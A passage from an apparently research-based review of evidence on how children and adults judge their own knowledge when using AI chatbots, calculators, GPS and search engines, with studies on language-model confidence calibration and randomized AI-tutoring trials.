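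The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, and Clerc and colleagues excluded 27 students who attended it but missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Students also had to remember the advice for only two days.

Neither the students' answers about AI nor their answers about their own metacognition reliably predicted how they dealt with the chatbot or how well they solved the problems. Abdelghani and colleagues had found some links of this kind, so the question remains open, but questionnaires are a weak substitute for observing whether children check.

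Little of this research covers younger children. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) introduces a game for eight- to ten-year-olds that is meant to record whether they check an AI's suggestions during a task.

### How well do language models convey doubt?

A chatbot could make checking easier by sounding unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information needed to do this. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which these probabilities matched accuracy better than the confidence the model stated when asked. Stated confidence may be less accurate because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that sound confident.

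Newer research also finds that the confidence a model expresses to users is less reliable than its internal probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several measures of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of the model's answers, verbal expressions such as "probably", and finally the numbers the model stated. Calibration was better in English than in the other six languages. A child sees only the words and numbers, which are even less reliable if she does not speak English.

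*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if it is right and about 0.90 if it is wrong.

Two models scored better than the human tester, but several did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline", which probably means guessing at random and stating the true odds. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

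A model can know a lot and still lose to honest guessing. With four options, a guesser who always says "25%" has an average penalty of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 95% sure has an average penalty of

0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27.

A child would do better to ask the model than the guesser. But, as with the child who was 90% sure of everything, the model's confidence would not help her find the wrong answers. Lowering that confidence to 70% on every answer would fix the calibration but cut the penalty only to 0.21, because the model would still have no resolution.

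It is also hard to express the right amount of doubt in ordinary sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls this problem "largely unsolved", though it presents a method of rewriting answers that brings their wording closer to the model's actual accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes matching accuracy from "faithful calibration", in which a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Faithful calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that assigned a very high probability to a false answer would faithfully state it without any hedge.

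These weaknesses matter more for children than for adults. Four-year-olds tend to follow whoever sounds sure, and in the music machine experiments, unlike adults, they did not later hold a speaker's misplaced confidence against her. Research cited by the Association for Psychological Science found that even adults are most likely to rely on a model when it sounds confident and they are unsure themselves. A child who asks a tutor for help is usually in that position. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty, so better signals of uncertainty could help.

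### Few mistakes to learn from

A tutor that is nearly always right may give a child little practice in checking. No experiment has directly tested this inference, which rests on the finding that children checked a new claim more after hearing obvious falsehoods. Evan Orticio, who led that research, told Scientific American that "oversanitizing" what children see may keep them from learning to tell true from false.

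Suppose a tutor gets 98% of answers right, a child asks it 20 questions a week, and she notices one in ten of its mistakes. She would get a wrong answer about every two and a half weeks but notice one only about every 25 weeks. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, most children stopped following their partner after two mistakes. Those mistakes came within minutes, and the game marked them with a red cross. The child with the tutor would take almost a year to notice two mistakes.

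A child who would have to check 50 answers to find one mistake could reasonably stop checking, since she has other things to do. But the mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. If most of them occur in one topic, or when she words a question badly, she could learn to check only then. She would need to notice several mistakes to see the pattern, though.

Children can also draw the wrong conclusion from a mistake. Ragone and colleagues cite research in which children stopped using an AI tool after a single error, even though it was helping them learn. An adult may therefore need to show children mistakes and explain them, as in the French workshop. Ozturk and colleagues' platform altered some of the chatbots' replies so that they were fluent but wrong, and students had lessons on spotting such errors. Afterwards, the middle- and high-school students said they understood these errors better,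 but the survey did not test whether they caught more of them.

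## Did calculators and satellite navigation weaken skills?

On the whole, calculators did not weaken schoolchildren's arithmetic, although one large review found signs of harm in fourth grade. Adults who rely heavily on satellite navigation tend to know less about the places they travel through, but it isn't clear how much of this the technology causes. Hardly any of this research examined whether people knew what they could still do without the tool.

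### Calculators in the classroom

Researchers began testing calculators in schools in the 1970s, when many parents and teachers feared that children who used them would never learn to multiply. In a typical study, one or more classes used calculators in mathematics lessons while other classes did not, and both groups took a test before and after.

The results depend on whether children could use calculators on the final test. If they could, a higher score might not mean that their own arithmetic had improved. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 studies, found that calculators improved computation, especially when children could also use them on the test. It found little evidence that calculators improved understanding.

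Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 studies and separated tests taken with calculators from tests taken without them. Students of all ages and abilities scored much higher on basic operations and problem solving when they could use calculators during the test. On tests without calculators, students who had used them alongside ordinary teaching did at least as well as other students in every grade except fourth, and average students often did better. In fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

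The fourth-grade result may be real, since American children practise long multiplication and division at about that age. But a review that looks at many grades separately can easily find one bad result by chance. In a later meta-analysis of 54 studies, Ellington (2003) found that students' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When students took the test without calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered them.

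Most of the children in these studies still had a teacher who taught them arithmetic and decided when they could use a calculator. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a child who used one for every sum from the age of six.

Hembree and Dessart also found that students who used calculators had a better opinion of themselves as mathematicians. This is the closest their review comes to self-assessment. The students may have gained confidence because they had learned more or because they took credit for the calculator's work.

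### Noticing a wrong answer

Calculator users also need to notice when an answer cannot be right, perhaps because they have pressed the wrong key. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested this in *When calculators lie* by rigging an on-screen calculator. They told American college students that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The calculator worked normally for the first two problems, then gave a wrong answer.

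In the first study, 120 students used the rigged calculator, which added 15% to two of the answers. Another 120 used a normal one. In the second study, with 120 students, the calculator added 120% to the same two answers and gave impossible answers to two further problems. The third study repeated the second with 122 students, who could win a gift card if they did well. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they entered the correct answer instead of the calculator's, or typed the problem in again. The table shows the percentage of calculator users who did either. (It is calculated from the numbers of students, because two of the published percentages for the third study do not match them.)

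| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

In all three studies, students with a better grasp of numbers, as measured by a separate test, were more likely to notice the calculator's errors. They used the calculator about as often as other students, so they were not avoiding the errors by working in their heads.

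Wording the problems as stories also made students more suspicious of wrong answers, but only when the errors were large. Half of the students saw the first two problems as bare numbers and half saw them as stories, in which 1994 − 1942 was a grandmother's age. An answer of 114 is more obviously wrong as an age than as a bare number. In the second study, the stories multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. Students who saw bare numbers were no more suspicious of a 120% error than of a 15% one.

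Two other changes made no clear difference. In the first study, LaCour and colleagues made some students wait four seconds for each answer, hoping they would start to estimate it themselves. In the third study, students offered the prize scored better on the other mathematics questions but were not more suspicious. Trying harder apparently does not help much if a student has no idea what the answer should look like.

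Students who became suspicious of one answer still went on using the calculator about as much as the others. They failed at control more than at monitoring, as did the French teenagers who judged a question for ChatGPT to be bad and used it anyway.

The studies do not show that calculators made the students uncritical, because they had no comparison group that had grown up without calculators. LaCour and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would now be almost impossible to find. The percentages also leave out students who solved the problem without the calculator. For −9 × −7, that was 48 of the 120 students in the second study, probably including many who would have spotted the error at once.

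In one problem, for which the calculator was not rigged, LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², which is negative because the square applies only to 5.25. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second study got it right. Many squared 5.25 correctly on the calculator but then wrongly decided that the minus sign would cancel out. Students can get a wrong answer even when the calculator does the arithmetic correctly, because they still have to interpret the problem.

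### Following a route and learning it

Satellite navigation, usually called GPS, takes over more of the task than a calculator does. Drivers who follow turn-by-turn directions don't have to choose a route, keep track of where they are or remember landmarks.

In an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008), three groups of people walked six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used paper maps, and the third had no aid but had walked each route once with an experimenter beforehand. At the end of each route, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route they had taken. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group who had been shown the route. The GPS group also walked further and stopped more often than either other group, though they were as likely to reach the destination.

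The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports three explanations from the researchers. The device was unfamiliar, its screen was often too small to show both the user and the destination, and its constant updates encouraged people to look down instead of around. The first two matter less now that most people carry a phone with a large screen. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the people without an aid had already seen each route.

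Later experiments suggest that the design of the tool matters. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people whose tool showed them the route followed it, and later recognised fewer scenes from the walk than people who had to plan a route using a paper map. *Get the unbalance right* cites evidence that systems designed to teach a mental map can help people find their way without reducing their knowledge of the area.

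All of these experiments tested whether people learned a particular place. Someone who remembers nothing of a route she followed on her phone may still learn the next route as well as ever without the phone. To show that GPS weakens the ability to learn places, researchers have to test people in a new place with no GPS.

### Thirteen drivers, three years later

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes.

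In one maze, 12 paths led from a centre surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and a pond. Drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would often go wrong, while one who had learned where the path lay in relation to the pyramids would still find it. In the other maze, drivers also drew a map from memory.

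Drivers with more GPS experience did worse on 5 of the 11 measures, including map drawing (a correlation of −0.22) and the number of landmarks they noticed (−0.26). These relationships are weak. GPS experience accounts for only about 5% of the differences in map-drawing scores.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers took the tests again. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to have improved less or declined more, for example in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and in the second round with the re-paired paths (−0.68). These correlations don't show that anyone got worse, since they would also appear if light users had improved and heavy users had stayed the same.

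The sample of 13 people was also very small. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 22 correlations with change over time and counted seven as significant, all in the direction they expected. One of the seven was only −0.32. By a conventional calculation, a correlation at least that strong in the expected direction would occur by chance about one time in six with 13 people. The strongest results are harder to dismiss, but Dahmani and Bohbot warn against firm conclusions and call for a larger study.

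### Which caused which?

A survey could find that heavy GPS users navigate worse even if GPS had not harmed anyone's sense of direction. Poor navigators might use GPS for five hours a week because they get lost without it, while good navigators use it for one.

*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes this explanation and its rival, that people lose a skill they stop practising, and points out that both could be true. A person who doubts her sense of direction may use GPS more, practise less, get worse and then rely on it even more. A third factor could also affect both GPS use and navigation skill. For example, a person who stops exploring on foot might use GPS more and get less practice at finding her way, without either causing the other.

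Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS was the cause. They reason that if poor navigators had been using it to compensate, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower. Heavy users did not (the correlation was 0.07), and those who used GPS most over the three years did not come to rate themselves lower either.

This argument assumes that people know how well they navigate, but the study's own results give reason to doubt that. Drivers' ratings of their sense of direction were unrelated to their performance in the maze with the map drawing. In the other maze, drivers who rated themselves higher learned faster but made more errors in the second round, which had re-paired paths. The correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating over time was 0.29, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship.

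Other studies do find that heavy GPS users rate themselves lower. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18 of them.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place, such as drawing a map of it | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
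| Wayfinding, such as reaching a destination efficiently | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The result for knowledge of a place combines two kinds of study whose findings differ. Five studies related this knowledge to people's usual GPS use or to the time they spent looking at a GPS-like map, and in all five, heavier users knew less. Six experiments compared people using GPS with people using something else, and those using GPS did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. If GPS were the main reason that heavy users know less, the experiments' results should be more consistent. But an experiment lasting an hour or so cannot reveal damage that takes years, and Miola and colleagues rated none of the six as having a low risk of bias.

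The wayfinding result is weak evidence about skill, because most of those experiments tested people while they were using GPS. They measured the person and the device together, just as a score on homework done with a tutor reflects both the child and the tutor. In one experiment, GPS users made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass but learned less about the layout of the place. Only one experiment tested wayfinding both before and after people used GPS, and it found no effect.

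*Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) reports that among 822 people in the United States, with an average age of 26, those who relied more on GPS did no worse in a navigation game. This study was also correlational, so it cannot rule out harm, but its sample was larger than any in Miola and colleagues' review.

The best evidence would come from randomly assigning people either to use GPS for most journeys or to avoid it for a year, then testing everyone without it. None of the studies in the review did this. The calculator research is stronger on this point because researchers controlled which classes used calculators.

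### Fading, never learning and no longer needing

People who say a technology has weakened a skill can mean three things. The skill may have faded in someone who once had it, as when an adult forgets how to do long division after twenty years of using spreadsheets. It may never have developed, because the person had the tool from the start. Or it may no longer be needed, like working out square roots by hand.

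Researchers who want to show that a skill has faded must test the same people more than once without the tool and compare them with people who kept practising. Showing that a tool stops a skill from developing requires a comparison between learners who have the tool and similar learners who don't. Tests of skill can't establish whether the skill is still needed, because that depends on what people want to do and what happens when the tool fails.

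Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up is about the fading of a skill people already had. The fourth-grade calculator result is more likely to be about a skill that did not develop, since the children were still learning arithmetic. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did not navigate worse on objective tests. One explanation the study offers is that they had formed their skills before GPS was common. If so, a tool may do less harm to people who learned the skill first. But those drivers may have used GPS because they lacked confidence.

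Whether people still need a skill can depend on where they live. Few city drivers would suffer much if they could no longer read a paper map. Dahmani and Bohbot describe Inuit communities in northern Canada, where people traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the stars. The most direct route on a GPS device may cross dangerous ground there, and a traveller who depends on the device could die if it stops working.

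These outcomes probably affect self-assessment in different ways, though researchers have hardly tested this. A person whose skill has faded may remember being good at it and expect to still be good at it. A child who never learned the skill has no such memory and may judge her ability by the work she does with the tool. If the skill is no longer needed, misjudging one's ability does little harm.

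Nearly all of the calculator studies in the two large meta-analyses involved schoolchildren, but Miola and colleagues' navigation review excluded anyone under 16. Few studies show whether people noticed a change in their own skill. In the navigation review, only Dahmani and Bohbot's study tracked both navigation and self-rated sense of direction over time, and it did so in 13 adults. The calculator meta-analyses measured children's attitudes, not their judgements of what they could do unaided.

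### From calculators to chatbots

Some of these lessons should apply to chatbots. To notice a wrong answer from any tool, a student needs some idea of what a right one looks like. LaCour and colleagues measured this knowledge with a test and found that it helped people notice wrong answers. But merely believing that they knew the subject did not help the French teenagers judge ChatGPT's answers.

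Research on AI use also faces the problem of cause and effect. If students who use AI heavily get lower marks, AI may have weakened their skills, or weaker students may have turned to it for help. Surveys alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so trials that randomly assign students to an AI tutor are very useful.

How people use the tool probably also matters. Topete and colleagues found that less able navigators reported using GPS more for turn-by-turn directions. But the functions people used most often were those, such as traffic estimates, that provide information nobody could get from a mental map. Students can similarly ask a chatbot for each step of a proof, as with turn-by-turn directions, or ask for an overview before trying the proof themselves, which is more like using a map. Recording only how many hours each student spent with the chatbot would not capture this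 difference.

So far, there is much less evidence about AI than about older technologies. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) searched only for reports of harm and found 584 empirical papers, of which 21 were about AI. Almost all of those 21 studied adults or university students, and most relied on self-reports. The review did not assess the quality of the papers, and because it left out benefits, the total cannot show whether technology does more harm than good.

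Chatbots also differ from these tools in ways that make the reassuring calculator results a poor guide. A chatbot can do the work that a calculator leaves to the child, which includes reading the problem, deciding what to calculate and judging whether the result makes sense, and it can write the explanation too. It can also misinterpret a clear question or give false information, whereas a calculator's wrong answers nearly always come from what the user typed. A child may never learn that a chatbot's account of the French Revolution was wrong, while a driver whom GPS has sent to the wrong street finds out on arrival.

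Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can prompt a child to estimate first, explain why her method failed or give her a similar problem to try alone. But teachers could decide when their classes used calculators, and put them away for a test or a term. They have much less control over a chatbot that a child uses at home for every subject.

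## Do search engines make people overrate their own knowledge?

Adults who have just looked something up online usually rate their own knowledge higher than adults who have not. The difference is often small, some experiments have failed to find it, and few researchers have checked the ratings against what people could do offline. Almost none of this work involved children.

### Remembering where instead of what

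In *Google effects on memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported four experiments on how memory changes when people expect to be able to look things up. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them than those who thought it would delete them. In another, the computer filed each statement in one of several folders, and people remembered the folder more often than the statement.

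Relying on the internet to remember things may be a sensible way to use memory. *One with the Cloud* (Ward, 2013) describes an older experiment in which dating couples learned a list together. The couples remembered more than pairs of strangers did, and each partner tended to remember different items. Psychologists call this transactive memory, in which each person remembers some things and knows who remembers the rest. Ward argues that the internet can take the partner's place.

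The typing experiments are weak evidence about the internet in particular. The Psychologist pointed out that they did not involve the internet, and that people might also forget things they had written in a notebook or told a friend. Schooler and Storm later found that people remember saved information less well only if they trust the computer to save it, and the same presumably applies to notebooks.

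Sparrow and colleagues' other experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. People answered a set of easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colours of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. If the hard questions had made them think of the internet, they should have been slower to name the colour of a word like "Google". The 2011 results fitted this prediction, but a large replication project published in 2018 found no such effect with 234 people.

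Sparrow objected that the replication had repeated words, used outdated computer terms and asked people to remember one number per block instead of one per word. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, changed all three and repeated the experiment in Germany. People took an average of 901 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 830 to other words after easy questions, compared with 821 and 825 after hard ones. The internet words should have slowed people more after the hard questions, but they did not. Hesselmann tested 117 people but analysed only the 89 aged 44 or under, departing from the original plan. Even so, two failed replications with larger samples than the original are good reason to doubt this effect, though they have no bearing on the typing experiments.

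A 2024 meta-analysis, also called *Google effects on memory*, found that heavy internet searching is associated with differences in mental effort, behaviour and how people judge their own minds. The effects seemed stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew more. Because the meta-analysis combines such different outcomes, it cannot show how much any one person forgets because of Google, and forgetting a fact is a different problem from thinking that one knows it.

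### Looking up zips and rating oneself on tornadoes

Fisher, Goddu and Keil turned to self-assessment in *Searching for Explanations* (2015), which reports nine experiments with adults. The basic procedure had two stages:

1. Everyone considered a few questions about how things work, such as how a zip works. Half of the people searched the internet for the explanations. The other half used no outside source.
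2. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as how tornadoes form or why Swiss cheese has holes. Nobody searched for these.

The people who had searched rated themselves higher in the second stage, although nothing they had read about zips could help them with tornadoes.

The researchers tested some of the simpler explanations for this effect. To check whether searchers felt knowledgeable because they had just read good explanations, one experiment had the other group read the same text without searching for it. The searchers still rated themselves higher. Searching did not raise people's ratings on questions about their own lives, which the internet could not answer, and this suggests that it does not make people more confident about everything.

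Another possibility is that searchers took "How well could you explain this?" to mean with the internet's help. To test this, the researchers asked people to choose the brain scan that would most resemble their own while answering. Searchers chose scans with more activity, which suggests that they were thinking of knowledge in their heads. The check is ingenious, but its value may be limited because few people know what a brain scan should look like.

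Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found it in four experiments, again comparing people who searched with people who only read the same explanations. But *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changed people's judgements of their own knowledge.

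A further experiment, with 184 people, tested whether searching for answers on one subject raises people's confidence about another. People who searched overestimated how well they would answer the questions they were searching for, but their confidence about a later, unrelated set did not rise. This is evidence against the most surprising part of the 2015 result, though there is better support for the less surprising finding that people overrate themselves on what they have just looked up.

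### Whose answer was it?

Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021) reports eight experiments, some of which the McCombs School of Business, where Ward works, describes in *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. People who took a knowledge test with Google expected to do better on a later test without it than people who had taken the first test unaided. They had been told they would have only their own memory for the later test, so they could not have been counting on Google's help.

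The last experiment tested whether people could tell where an answer had come from. Participants answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia, which gave the same answers. According to PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory*, they then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and more often credited their own knowledge for answers they had found online.

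Ward's explanation begins with speed. Asking a friend involves finding her and waiting while she thinks. Google can answer before people have finished searching their own memory, so they never find out whether they would have remembered. The answer may then look familiar, and they conclude that they knew it all along. Fisher gave a similar explanation in NPR's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), saying that when we search, we are not "forced to face our own ignorance".

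Suppose a student gets 20 quiz questions. He can recall 8 of the answers, would recognise another 6 if he saw them, and doesn't know the other 6. If he looks up all 20 straight away, 14 answers seem familiar, so he may expect to score 70% on a similar quiz without his phone, when he would really score about 40%. If he has to try writing down each answer before looking it up, he gets stuck on 12 questions, which makes it much harder to believe afterwards that he knew 14 of the answers.

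This example treats the answers as the cause of the illusion, but in one of the 2015 experiments, Fisher and colleagues found that people rated themselves higher even after searches that turned up nothing useful. A familiar-looking answer can't explain that. Perhaps the act of searching also makes people feel connected to a store of knowledge, or there are two effects with different causes.

Eliseev and Marsh found a more ordinary cause than a merging of mind and machine. They showed some people a list of search results, with the usual short previews, before the people read an explanation. These people were as confident as those who had done a search, apparently because the previews made the explanation seem familiar. Eliseev's doctoral dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, reports nine experiments, including some on translations and word-search puzzles, and concludes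 that searching raises confidence only when the search provides cues that increase it.

### Inflated by searching or deflated by failing?

Most of these experiments compare people who searched with people who did not. If the searchers rate themselves more highly, searching may have raised their self-ratings, or answering questions unaided may have lowered the other group's. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which people lowered their estimates of their own knowledge, memory and intelligence after a hard test. Similarly, people who have just failed to explain how a zip works may well feel less able to explain how tornadoes form.

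For a learner, the two possibilities have much the same effect, because the searcher misses a useful correction either way. But they differ on whether search engines do damage. If failure lowers confidence and searching leaves it unchanged, the search engine preserves an existing error without adding a new one.

*Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2022) provides some evidence on whether search engines make people overrate their own knowledge. In its second study, 266 American adults first tried to answer 15 trivia questions from memory. One group then looked up the answers, another received them without searching, and a control group did neither. Everyone rated their own abilities from 1 to 5 and predicted their score on a similar quiz without a search engine.

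| After trying the questions | Thinking | Memory | Finding information | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the answers | 3.91 | 3.70 | 4.28 | 67% |
| Received the answers | 3.69 | 3.38 | 4.08 | 65% |
| Neither | 3.92 | 3.36 | 4.08 | 64% |

The results are mixed. People who searched rated their memories higher than the control group did, which looks like overrating. They rated their thinking ability about the same as the control group did, while people who were simply given the answers rated theirs lower. The searchers' higher rating of their ability to find information may be accurate, since they had just found 15 answers. Predicted scores did not differ reliably.

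A boost in confidence can also make people's self-ratings more accurate. In a third study, Flanagin and Lew asked 472 people how well they thought they had done compared with others. People in the lower half overrated themselves whether or not they had searched. The best performers tended to underrate themselves, but access to the answers removed that tendency.

To show overconfidence, researchers have to measure performance, which Fisher and colleagues did not do. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) measured it in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. They gave 166 people up to 15 minutes to write each explanation, with or without the internet, and independent raters scored the results. On a seven-point scale, people overestimated their answers by an average of 0.55 points when they had used the internet and 0.25 when they had not. This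 small difference was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

Even this is not a measure of unassisted self-assessment, because people were judging answers they had written with the internet's help.

### Slower answers, and answering first

If quick answers cause the illusion, slower ones should weaken it. Ward tested this with a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. People who used it were no more confident in their own knowledge than people who worked unaided, and they did not predict higher scores on a later test. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, also found that easier searching raised people's confidence in their own knowledge.

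It is less clear why the delay works. Twenty-five seconds is long enough to try to remember the answer and fail, so people may have learned something about their own memories while they waited. A shorter pause had no such benefit in Flanagin and Lew's first study. They assigned 178 adults to search at once, to think for six seconds and then search, or to answer all the questions before searching for any. The first two groups expected to get about 73% on a similar quiz without a search engine. The group that had answered first expected 62%.

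People can apparently think about a question without noticing that they don't know the answer, but having to write an answer down makes this hard to miss. *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) describes an experiment by Ward in which people wrote down their own answers before searching, and it also pointed to a benefit from answering first. In Flanagin and Lew's second study, where everyone answered first, there was no reliable difference in predicted scores. Together, these results make answering first the best-supported remedy. But Flanagin and Lew did not give people the later quiz, so nobody knows whether 62% was an accurate prediction or just a lower one.

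The same remedies seem to work for help that doesn't come from the internet. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) reported eight experiments with 2,440 adults on tasks that included remembering facts and solving problems. People tended to credit themselves with the result when help came immediately and automatically. Their calibration improved when the help was delayed or when they had to choose to receive it.

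Someone who must decide whether to take help has to ask herself if she needs it. Participants in the search experiments didn't make that decision. They were told to look up every question, including those they could have answered, so they learned nothing about their own knowledge from typing the query. The benefit of choosing whether to take help is therefore compatible with the finding that people who search actively think more highly of themselves than people who are handed the answers.

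Mattes and Pieschl tried another approach and showed people the criteria that raters would use. People's judgements became more accurate, which suggests that part of what looks like misplaced confidence is a misunderstanding of the task. For example, someone who thinks a good explanation of tornadoes needs two sentences will be satisfied too early, with or without the internet.

### When children start using outside aids

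Children use objects to reduce mental work well before they can use a search engine. In *Developmental origins of cognitive offloading*, Armitage, Bulley and Redshaw (2020) tested 258 children aged 4 to 11 on problems that required them to imagine a picture turned upright. The children could do this in their heads or turn the picture by hand on a turntable. In the first study, even the youngest used the turntable more often when the picture was further from upright, which is also when adults take longer to do the task mentally.

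In the second study, turning the picture helped on only some problems. Younger children often turned it even when it didn't help, while older children were more likely to turn it only when it did. So four-year-olds already offload more when a task is harder, but children take years to stop offloading when they don't need to.

Younger children can also notice that they might forget something (monitoring) without doing anything useful about it (control). In a 2018 study by Redshaw and colleagues, 63 children aged about 7 to 13 had to remember to carry out instructions later in a computer game, and they could set themselves reminders. Children of all ages predicted that they would do worse when there was more to remember, but only the older ones set more reminders when they expected to do worse.

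These studies mostly vary how hard the task is for everybody. A child could learn to use the turntable for upside-down pictures without judging her own ability. Researchers would learn more by finding out which problems each child fails without the aid and checking whether she uses it on those in particular, as some of the help-seeking experiments with younger children did.

Armitage and colleagues studied when children use an aid. They did not test whether using it makes children think they are better at picturing rotations, which would be the equivalent of Fisher and Ward's question. There seems to be no published experiment in which children search the internet and then judge what they know without it. The closest research concerns what children believe about learning. Richardson and colleagues (2021) describe evidence that young children underestimate how much people need instruction,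 and Mills and Keil (2004) found that children overrate their understanding of how things work even more than adults do.

Children might be especially prone to overrating their knowledge after a search, because they have more overconfidence that a failed attempt to answer from memory would correct. But a seven-year-old who types slowly, misspells "tornado" and cannot follow the first page she opens does not get the quick, easy search that Ward blames for the effect in adults.

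## Do children learn more or less with an AI tutor?

Students usually do better work while AI is helping them, but they don't always learn more. On later tests without AI, some groups that had used it scored higher than students who never had it, some scored about the same, and some scored lower. AI seems to harm learning most when students have it do their practice for them. Most of the evidence comes from secondary-school students and adults, so researchers know much less about younger children.

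### A plain chatbot against one with guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which took place in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had guardrails that made it give hints from teachers instead of solutions. A third group practised without AI. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

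During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

These percentages are relative, so if the students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group averaged about 50. The practice problems must have been hard, because the GPT Tutor group could score 127% higher on them only if the students without AI averaged below 44%.

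Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Students who copy a solution get the marks without practising. It is less clear why the GPT Tutor group did much better than students without AI during practice but no better on the exam. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. But that is hard to reconcile with their practice grades, which were the highest of any group. Perhaps the hints helped students complete steps that they still could not do alone.

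Chatbots have improved a lot since 2023. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, note that newer versions of ChatGPT have mostly overcome the weaknesses in maths that researchers described by mid-2024. Students can now get better explanations, but they can also copy answers with less risk of being wrong.

### Help after a mistake

In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a newer tutor on more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. For one class period, the students watched a video and practised maths on a platform called NUMI. A random half saw a worked solution when they made a mistake. The other half had an AI tutor that took them through the problem step by step. It could also help them start a problem by asking them to choose between the right first step and a tempting wrong one.

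The researchers also randomly assigned half of the students to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. They expected the rule to give students a reason to learn from the tutor, because anyone who clicked through an explanation without thinking would still have to solve the next problem.

Under the mastery rule, students with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer but took nearly three minutes longer. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the tutor also affected which students made mistakes.

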